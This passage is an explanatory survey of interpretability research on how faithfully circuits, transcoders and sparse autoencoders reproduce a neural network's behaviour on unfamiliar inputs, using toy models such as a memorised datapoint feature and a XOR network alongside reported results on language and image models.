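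Some heads also changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever more brackets have closed than opened. Li and colleagues identified a type of head whose behaviour on familiar strings suggested it would attend to the valid positions in unfamiliar ones, but a quarter of these heads consistently attended to the violations instead. Still, attention patterns on familiar strings helped to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. Knowledge of a network's internals can therefore help predict its behaviour even if it doesn't provide a surrogate that matches the network.

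### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions nested at most three deep. They tested the models on other Java functions, on more deeply nested ones, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time with singular value decomposition and measured how often the simplified and original models predicted the same character.

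Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, but the gap depended on what the model had to predict. The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them. It was larger for closing brackets and largest for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names.

Much of the gap for repeated words came from one head. It appeared to be part of an *induction head* mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a function contains "totalPrice" and later "totalP", the mechanism makes "r" more likely. When Friedman and colleagues reduced this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The removed dimensions apparently matter more for copying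 in unfamiliar languages than in Java.

These figures include only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The surrogates matched it less often overall when it was wrong, and its mistakes are often what people most want to anticipate. The gap between Java and the other data was generally smaller for these mistakes, though.

Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap overall, unlike in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model can often use the surrounding code to predict the next bracket, without precise matching. The artificial strings offered no such clues because their bracket types were random. A further test supports this explanation. For closing brackets alone, agreement was somewhat lower on more deeply nested Java code, and the gap grew when the researchers randomised the bracket types and added more types.

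A third task, in which models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, also gave mixed results. The training data contained the verb "jump" only as an isolated word, and one test used it in new combinations. The simplified models matched the original as well on these combinations as on familiar instructions. Earlier research found that models that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the other verbs probably suit it too. When the test sequences were longer than any in training, the simplified models matched the original slightly but consistently less well.

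All these transformers were tiny compared with current language models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. An explanation of a network's behaviour usually involves several components, and Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying them together could cause larger gaps.

### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers keep as their explanation of one behaviour. They leave its components and connections unchanged but stop the rest of the network from responding to the actual input, typically by setting the other parts to zero or giving them values from an altered prompt. The circuit is then a surrogate, and its fitting distribution is the set of prompts used to find it.

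Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits work on other versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including addition and naming the object in a given box, and used three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They scored the circuits with

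faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_network − m_empty)

where m is the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's, and "empty" means that every component receives values from the altered prompt. A circuit with the same margin as the network scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty version scores 0.

They then compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7, so 100 of the 272 attempts failed. On the task of completing a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

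The largest drop they describe occurred in prompts that listed the contents of eight boxes and then asked about one of them. A circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although only the position of the answer differed. The circuits for these two positions shared only 41% of the connections found in either, compared with 60 to 76% for neighbouring positions.

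Another experiment suggests that missing information can cause such failures. Rai and colleagues found circuits for addition, for the box task with two boxes, and for an equal mixture of both, each time keeping 5% of the connections in the language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
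| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performed as well as the specialised ones, so 5% of the connections was enough to cover both tasks. Each specialised circuit failed on the other task because its connections were chosen without any prompts from that task. But the mixed circuit is harder to interpret. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, and the faithfulness scores don't show that two mechanisms are involved.

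Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting the prompts by which connections matter for each one and finding a separate circuit for each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the sorting mostly put the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Assigning a new prompt to a group also remains an open problem, so someone with an unfamiliar prompt might not know which circuit to use.

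The circuit with the better faithfulness score can also have worse held-out performance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found this in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, the rate rose from 24% to 46% when the researchers replaced the values of components outside the circuit with averages instead of values from other inputs.

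How much a network's circuits change may depend on both the shift and the network. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies circuits for each class of object in 48 image classifiers and compares them across styles of image. A classifier scores high when the circuit for each class stays similar across styles and remains distinct from the circuits for other classes. Classifiers with higher scores tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar styles, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This suggests that a circuit found on familiar images is most likely to no longer hold for unfamiliar ones in the networks that lose the most accuracy.

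### Circuits that outperform their network

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to make circuits depend less on the examples used to find them. For each class of image, such as crocodiles, they started with 50 photographs, deleted each one with a probability of 60%, and ran a standard discovery method on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times with different deletions and kept only the components whose true inclusion rate, judging from these runs, was almost certainly above 95%.

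This procedure comes with a guarantee. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, the decision to include a component stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

examples, rounded down. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 photographs. In some language tasks, the researchers deleted 99% of the prompts each time, which raised r to as much as 59. In every case, the guarantee concerns which components are in the circuit. It doesn't limit how far the circuit's outputs can differ from the network's on new inputs.

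Anani and colleagues tested the image circuits on shifted data. The accuracies below are for ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. The last column is calculated from the gap between the network's accuracy and the certified circuit's, in the same way as the earlier fidelity limits for rule sets on medical data.

| Images | Network's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy | Certified circuit's accuracy | Highest possible fidelity of the certified circuit |
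|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 65% |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 13% |

When the images change, the certified circuits keep their accuracy but the network loses accuracy, so the circuits' fidelity to the network must fall. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits match the network's answers at most 13% of the time, while the ordinary circuits could match them up to 47% of the time.

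The high accuracies are also less impressive than they look. The researchers derive and test each circuit on images of a single class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. They also report each circuit's accuracy at the size that worked best on the test images, a size that someone with only ordinary photographs couldn't know in advance. On a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, certified circuits were at most about two percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones.

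Part of the improvement seems to come from removing spurious features that the network relies on. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the discarded components responded to hands and wrists. If the network uses a wrist as evidence for a watch, it may fail on a watch lying on a table, and a circuit without those components would not reveal that risk.

The language results are more encouraging. In one task, GPT-2 had to give a year later than the one in the prompt, and the shifted prompts included a long distraction before the answer. The certified circuit used only 0.8% of the network's connections, yet both it and the network were right on all 100 shifted prompts. On a harder task, naming the person who receives an object, the network was right on 79% of shifted prompts and the certified circuit on 91%, so they disagreed on at least 12%.

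## How transcoders can match a layer and still compute something else

A transcoder is a new layer with its own weights, unlike a circuit, which consists of the network's own components. Training makes the transcoder's outputs resemble those of the MLP layer it replaces, but doesn't require it to compute them the same way. If the two layers work differently, they can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still diverge on unusual inputs.

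### What the training rewards

A transcoder receives the same list of numbers, x, as the MLP layer. Each feature i computes an activation aᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), where the weights eᵢ are the feature's *encoder* and bᵢ is a constant. The feature then adds aᵢ(x) times another list, its *decoder*, to the output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, chose the weights that minimise the average of the following sum over a text corpus:

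reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output. The penalty rises when more features are active, and λ sets its weight.

This is a *per-layer transcoder*, which imitates one MLP layer using only that layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each. The imitation of layer 5's output is therefore a sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 5, and training fits all the layers together. The sparsity penalty for each feature is λ·tanh(c × decoder size × activation), where c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, every clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, so the total is roughly λ times the number of active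 features.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. When the network completed an analogy about capital cities, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

Both kinds of training minimise an average error, as the fitting of other surrogates does, so rare activations have little influence. If one kind of activation occurs once in a million tokens, a squared error of 1 on it adds only 0.000001 to the average. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. They hope to limit this by training on varied text and by making the transcoder reproduce every layer's output, not just the final layer's.

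Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether a transcoder finds the right features when they are known. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They then fitted a transcoder with the same width and sparsity to one of these layers, so an exact copy was possible. Its normalised error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output weights and the closest decoder vector was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The average gives every neuron equal weight, so rarely active neurons may account for much of the mismatch.

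### A memorised input

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder memorises an input that the source layer doesn't treat specially. Olah calls the work very preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

The source layer outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

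Most coordinates of a typical input are 0, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. Trained on such inputs, the transcoder finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ′ p·x − b)

to the output. Here λ′ is a scale factor, separate from the weight of the penalty, and p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*.

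With λ′ = 1 and b = 2, the feature matches the source exactly at p. The three coordinates add up to 3, the ReLU gives 1 after b is subtracted, and both the feature and the source output p. At (1, 1, 0.5), with the other coordinates at 0, the sum is 2.5, so the feature outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the source outputs (1, 1, 0.5). At (1, 1, 0), the sum is 2 and the feature outputs 0.

The transcoder's other features can supply some of what is missing, but Olah found that the features for the first three coordinates had rotated so that they output 0 at p. For example, the feature for x₁ might become ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and the other two might change in the same way. The whole transcoder would then give (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) at (1, 1, 0.5), which is closer but still wrong. The rotation also causes errors elsewhere. At (0, −1, 0), the new feature for x₁ outputs 0.5, but the source's first output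 is 0.

The datapoint feature causes few errors on the training data because it is almost always off. It switches on only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be nonzero. If each coordinate is nonzero 10% of the time, the feature switches on for about one in 48,000 of the random inputs. A held-out set from the same distribution would therefore contain very few inputs that show what the feature does near p.

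### Why repetition and sparsity are both necessary

Three active ordinary features already give the exact output at p, so memorising p would not lower the transcoder's loss without a sparsity penalty. The datapoint feature, however, can give the same output alone. If the penalty is about λ per active feature, memorising p lowers the loss by about 2λ each time p occurs.

Without repetition, this saving would have no effect on the average, because random inputs are almost never near p. If p makes up a share r of the training data, the average saving is about 2λr. A datapoint feature is worthwhile if this saving exceeds the penalty for the errors it introduces. This agrees with Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form.

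Large text corpora contain many repeated passages, such as software licences, and a language model may have memorised some of them. A datapoint feature would then describe the model accurately. But a transcoder can develop the same kind of feature when the model has memorised nothing, so finding one doesn't show whether the model has memorised the passage.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

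Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes. A layer's *Jacobian* at a given input is a table of slopes, in which the entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. For the first three coordinates at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Source layer | Datapoint feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
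| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs at p are identical, but in the source each output depends only on its own input, while in the datapoint feature each depends on all three. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for this difference to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Six entries differ by 1 here, so the penalty is 6.

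Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take a huge amount of computation, because its layers have thousands of inputs and outputs. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results, which requires only each layer's response to a change in one direction. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² over many random vectors equals the full penalty. In this example, there are eight possible vectors with entries of 1 or −1. The two whose entries are all equal give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6.

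Adding this penalty removed the datapoint feature in the toy model, though the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

One of Olah's two reservations is that a transcoder can reduce the penalty without adopting the source's mechanism, by using features with large weights and very negative constants. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) outputs only 0.01 at x = 1 but has a slope of 100 there. Such a feature can correct a slope while adding little to the output or to a penalty on the size of activations. The tanh penalty helps because it comes closer to counting active features, and Olah also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

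An exact match to the Jacobian also isn't the right goal because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. If one concept activates ten neurons that also help to represent others, the Jacobian contains one strong response for the active concept and nine weak ones that arise because the concepts share neurons. A readable transcoder should leave out the weak responses.

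Sparsity also makes an exact match impossible. Each active feature responds to changes in only one direction of the input, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. Google's language model Gemma 3 4B represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, and an MLP layer in it can respond to changes in far more than 50 independent directions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes the same contrast between transcoders and ordinary MLP layers.

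Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that larger transcoders matched the layer's Jacobian less well. They proposed units that each apply a linear transformation instead of adding a fixed vector. With the same number of active units, these matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, but the new units' roles in the computation are harder to interpret.

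### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also diverge from a network by leaving out intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

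- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer computes the answer, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with eight active features, all in the first layer. Four of them activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and each set the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four activated when an XOR was false and cancelled unwanted outputs. The transcoder had therefore replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data kept both steps, because its first-layer features can't write the final answer, while its second-layer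 features can read the results of the first step.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty depends on the combined size of all of a feature's decoders, so once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little. Four decoders of size 1 have a combined size of √4 = 2, so the penalty for a feature that writes to four layers is at most twice the penalty for one that writes to a single layer. With four separate features, the penalty would be four times as large.

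Inputs other than 1 and −1 can reveal the difference. At a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the source has e = 3 and f = g = h = 0, so it outputs 2. The trained transcoder's output there depends on its exact weights, but a simple lookup table illustrates what can happen. It copies e, f, g and h exactly and computes the answer directly from the inputs as the sum of four features:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

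This sum is correct for all 16 original inputs. With b = −1 and c = d = 1, the two models give:

| a | Source's answer | Lookup table's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |

The models match at a = 3 by coincidence, and anyone who tested only that value would miss the disagreement on either side of it. Neither model gives a sensible Boolean answer for these inputs, but the table still predicts the source's outputs poorly.

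Changing an intermediate value also reveals the shortcut. When a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both models output 1. If an experimenter then sets e to 0, the source's output falls to 0, but the table's stays at 1 because the table does not use e.

### Is faithfulness only about new inputs?

In an online discussion of this work, one reader asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on other data, but thought faithfulness required more than that. Two networks might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. The reader didn't dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithful explanations only if they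 led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

The reader's standard is enough for someone who wants to predict a network's outputs, and either multiplication network would be a perfect surrogate for the other for that purpose. Lange's standard matters to someone who plans to change the network's internals. Removing the step that adds numbers would affect the two networks differently, just as setting e to 0 affects the source but not the lookup table.

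### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same shortcut in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations. Lange and colleagues studied how the language model Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from a common software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer transcoders showed some memorisation working alongside general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those general features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This supports the per-layer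 explanation, but not conclusively, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. Jakob Hansen reported that trying this on Qwen 3 models made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. But active features don't always concentrate in early layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a method that keeps a fixed number of active features per token and learns during training which layers they come from. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, they were concentrated in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. Middle-layer features can still write directly to later layers, skipping the steps between, so this result doesn't rule out shortcuts.

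### Features that match individual neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses Jacobians to identify which transcoder features reflect the original layer. The paper calls a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder align closely with the input and output weights, respectively, of a single MLP neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, these made up about 9% of one transcoder's features but accounted for 64% of all feature activations.

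The scores here are cosine similarities between two Jacobians, each treated as one long list of numbers. The datapoint feature in Olah's example would score 0.58 at p, even though its output there is exactly right. The transcoder for layer 22 scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

A perfect score is impossible with so few active features, but this limit explains only part of the shortfall. In the later layers of several Gemma models, keeping only the same number of the layer's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

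Neuron features also affect the model's behaviour. In a transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features related to arithmetic cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Many of the other features vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

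| Features in the transcoder | With a match in the other run | Neuron features among the matches |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

In the largest transcoder, only about 2% of features had a match. The training data and objective therefore don't determine most individual features, although two transcoders with different features might still produce similar outputs. These transcoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, and the result was different for a version with 262,000 features that instead gives each feature its own activation threshold. About 67,000 of its features had a match, but only about 13,000 of all its features were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski can't yet explain the other matched features.

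They also built replacement models from the MLP layers' own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and passing the result through one additional trained matrix. They compared each replacement model's next-token probabilities with the original model's using *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the two are identical. With the matrix, the pruned neurons had a lower divergence than transcoders did, despite a higher reconstruction error. Without it, their divergence was high. The comparison may favour the neurons, because part of the matrix's training directly reduced KL divergence, whereas transcoder training usually targets only reconstruction and sparsity.

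Transcoders were much better than individual neurons at isolating some specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair. For individual neurons, the figure was close to 0%. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these concepts as separate units.

In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote mostly to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. However, if several layers do compute a concept together, a feature for that concept wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

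### What local slopes reveal about distant inputs

If two layers give the same output at some input but have different slopes there, they must disagree on some nearby inputs. If the slopes also match and both layers are made of ReLU units, the layers agree as the input changes until a unit in either one switches on or off, and can diverge after that.

Matching slopes may not make a surrogate agree with its source on new inputs, as the lookup table for the Boolean network shows. On all 16 original inputs, the table matches both the source's answer and that answer's slopes with respect to a, b, c and d. (For eight of these inputs, the source's final unit is exactly at its switching point, where software normally sets the slope to 0.) A penalty on differences in those slopes would therefore be zero, yet the models disagree at a = 2. Comparing slopes with respect to e would reveal the skipped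 step, because the source's answer responds to e when both XORs are true and the table's answer never does.

Slopes constrain distant outputs if they match along the whole path. If two layers agree at the start and their slopes along the path differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most ε × t after a distance t. Checking this requires slopes all along the path, but a text corpus may contain few activations near most of it. Synthetic activations could fill these gaps, but the analyst would have to decide which ones matter, as with other synthetic queries.

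Larger changes to the activations are a more direct test. Ameisen and colleagues built a version of a model from their cross-layer transcoder and corrected it to agree exactly with the original, then altered activations in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared difference of at least 0.36, so most of the error one layer after the change was in the direction of the effect, not its size.

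## Replacement models on unfamiliar text

The toy models of Olah and of Lange and colleagues show how a transcoder can go wrong, but not how often this happens in real language models. Researchers have published several measurements of how well replacement models match their networks on ordinary text, but very few on unfamiliar text.

### Agreement on ordinary text

These are some of the published rates at which a replacement model and its source have the same most likely next token:

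| Replacement model | Inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | Varied passages, only at tokens that the source predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues, reasoning model | Text written by the source | 90.8% |
| Mao and colleagues, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Prompts from three memory tasks, one token each | 98.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues took their passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the books removed. Their transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active at a time.

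The highest figure, 98.7%, comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They studied language models that store facts about a user between conversations, using transcoders for every MLP layer of four Qwen-3 models. The models had to extract a fact, decide whether to change a stored one, or answer a question from memory. For each task, they compared the source model's predictions with the replacement model's on 50 prompts, at a single position right after a fixed piece of formatting. The 98.7% therefore means that 148 of 150 predictions matched. In the decision task, the source model was choosing between only four commands. The larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, scored between 97.3% and 98.7%.

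Ameisen and colleagues tested only the harder tokens, so the gap between 50% and 98.7% doesn't show that one set of transcoders is better than the other. Neither paper reports the same replacement model's agreement on both ordinary and unfamiliar text, so neither shows how much fidelity drops. Shabalin and Piotrowski also evaluated their replacement models on ordinary web pages. Friedman and colleagues came closest to measuring the drop directly, using unfamiliar programming languages, but they simplified single attention heads in very small models.

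### A held-out score that favours the wrong substitute

In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) compared substitutes for parts of a language model on two kinds of text. They replaced consecutive blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and an MLP layer, with an *affine map*, which turns a token's list of numbers h into h + Wh + b. The rest of the model stayed frozen. They fitted the matrix W and the constants b on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 collection, then tested the altered model on other text from WikiText-2 and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels.

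The map was meant to reduce computation, and for GPT-2 it is a matrix with 590,000 entries, too many for a person to read. But anyone who builds a replacement model faces the same choice of what to fit. One option is *reconstruction*, which fits the map so that its output resembles the output of the blocks it replaces. The other is to fit the map so that the whole model predicts the next token as well as possible.

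In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced two blocks at three places in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated each fit with the training text in three different orders. On WikiText-2, training on the next token gave a lower loss than reconstruction in all nine comparisons. The average difference was 0.1901 nats, which means the probability of the correct token was about 21% higher, as a geometric average. On LAMBADA, reconstruction gave the lower loss in all nine, by an average of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.07 nats at the three places. The ranking also reversed at all five places they tested in GPT-2, where they compared next-token training with a least-squares version of reconstruction.

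These losses measure how well the altered models predict text, not how closely they match the original model. Yu and colleagues also compared the altered models' outputs with the original's on WikiText-2. The maps trained to predict the next token produced outputs farther from the original's, even though they predicted the text better. At two of the three places, the altered model even predicted Wikipedia better than the intact model did, so the map had apparently learned something about Wikipedia that the missing blocks did not contain. That did not help on the novels, where the altered model had a higher loss than a model with the two blocks simply deleted.

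Choosing the fitting objective by held-out loss on WikiText-2 would have favored next-token training every time, even though it always produced the worse model for novels. The held-out articles resemble the fitting articles, so a substitute can lower its loss by learning whatever is peculiar to them. Measuring agreement with the source model would have avoided the mistake here, because reconstruction was already ahead on that measure before the shift to novels. However, closer agreement does not always mean lower loss. Yu and colleagues predicted that substitutes in GPT-2 with outputs closer to the original's would also have lower losses, and this failed at all five places. It is safer to choose the objective by measuring agreement on a second collection of text, unlike the one used for fitting.

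The reversal may be unusually strong in this experiment. The fitting text for Qwen3 came from only 21 articles, while Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoders on about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens. An affine map also has very limited capacity because, unlike the missing attention layers, it can't move information between tokens.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Researchers know more about *sparse autoencoders*. Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder, a decoder and many features, few of which are active at once, but it learns to reproduce its own input. Researchers train it on the activations at one point in a network to find out which concepts those activations represent. It describes what the network has computed up to that point, but doesn't perform any step of the computation.

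The features depend on the text used for training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that text unlike a model's own training data leads to features that reflect the text more than the model. They therefore had each model write the training text itself, usually about 100 million tokens, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document. For comparison, they used collections of instructions and answers, which were unfamiliar to the two Pythia language models because nobody had trained these models to follow instructions. They trained two autoencoders on each kind of text, with different random starting weights, and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

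| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN instructions | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave the most consistent features, though for the smaller model only FLAN was clearly worse. This advantage disappeared in comparisons with ordinary web text. Across five other models and two web collections, each model's own text gave fewer matching features than web text in nine of ten comparisons.

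Matching features don't guarantee good reconstruction, so Cho and colleagues also put the reconstructed activations back into the models and measured how much this harmed next-token prediction on five collections of text. Across the five, autoencoders trained on the models' own text did less harm than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and about as much as those trained on the Pile. In five of seven models, the features of the autoencoders trained on the models' own text were also less likely to respond often to random strings of tokens.

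The training text therefore matters, but using text generated by the model doesn't solve distribution shift in general, because users send prompts that the model would hardly ever generate. Generated text can also be narrow in other ways. For example, the first tokens of the documents that Gemma 2B generated covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

### Concepts in new combinations

A sparse autoencoder can fail on a new combination of concepts even if each concept appeared in its training data. Suppose that activations consist of three numbers, one each for the concepts A, B and C, and that the training data contain only A with B, or (1, 1, 0), and B with C, or (0, 1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each pair reconstructs these data perfectly. It also has a lower sparsity penalty than an autoencoder with a separate feature for each concept, because it uses one active feature at a time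 instead of two. If A then occurs with C, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and the closest the autoencoder can get is (⅓, ⅔, ⅓). The squared error is two thirds of the activation's squared length, and the strongest concept in the reconstruction is B, which is absent from the input.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran a more realistic version of this test. They gave known concepts random strengths and compressed these into artificial activations with fewer numbers than there were concepts. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data, then used the learned features to predict whether one concept was strong or weak in those combinations.

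The task was solvable, since predictions were about 97% correct when the researchers supplied the true direction of each concept and solved a separate optimisation problem for every input. This held for anything from 50 to 10,000 concepts. Features from sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over the raw activations, even with more training data.

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with the slower optimisation. This hardly helped, because many of the directions were wrong. An older method of learning the directions worked much better with up to 500 concepts. In that range, its predictions were 92% correct, compared with 83% for a simple classifier on the raw activations. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to find the right directions.

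The researchers then tested activations from two real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so the size of the problem in real models is still unknown.

Transcoders probably share some of this weakness. They are trained with a similar sparsity penalty, so they may combine concepts that always occur together into one feature. Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder had an error of 1%, but its directions were about 45 degrees off, which suggests that low error doesn't guarantee correct directions in transcoders either.

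The consequences could be milder for transcoders. When researchers put an autoencoder's reconstruction into a network's main stream of activations, it replaces everything the network has computed up to that point. A transcoder replaces only what one MLP layer adds, and the rest passes through unchanged. It can also match the layer on a new combination of concepts without separating them correctly, as long as its features add up to the right output. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test transcoders, so their results give a reason to run the same experiment on transcoders but don't show how transcoders would do.

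### Error terms

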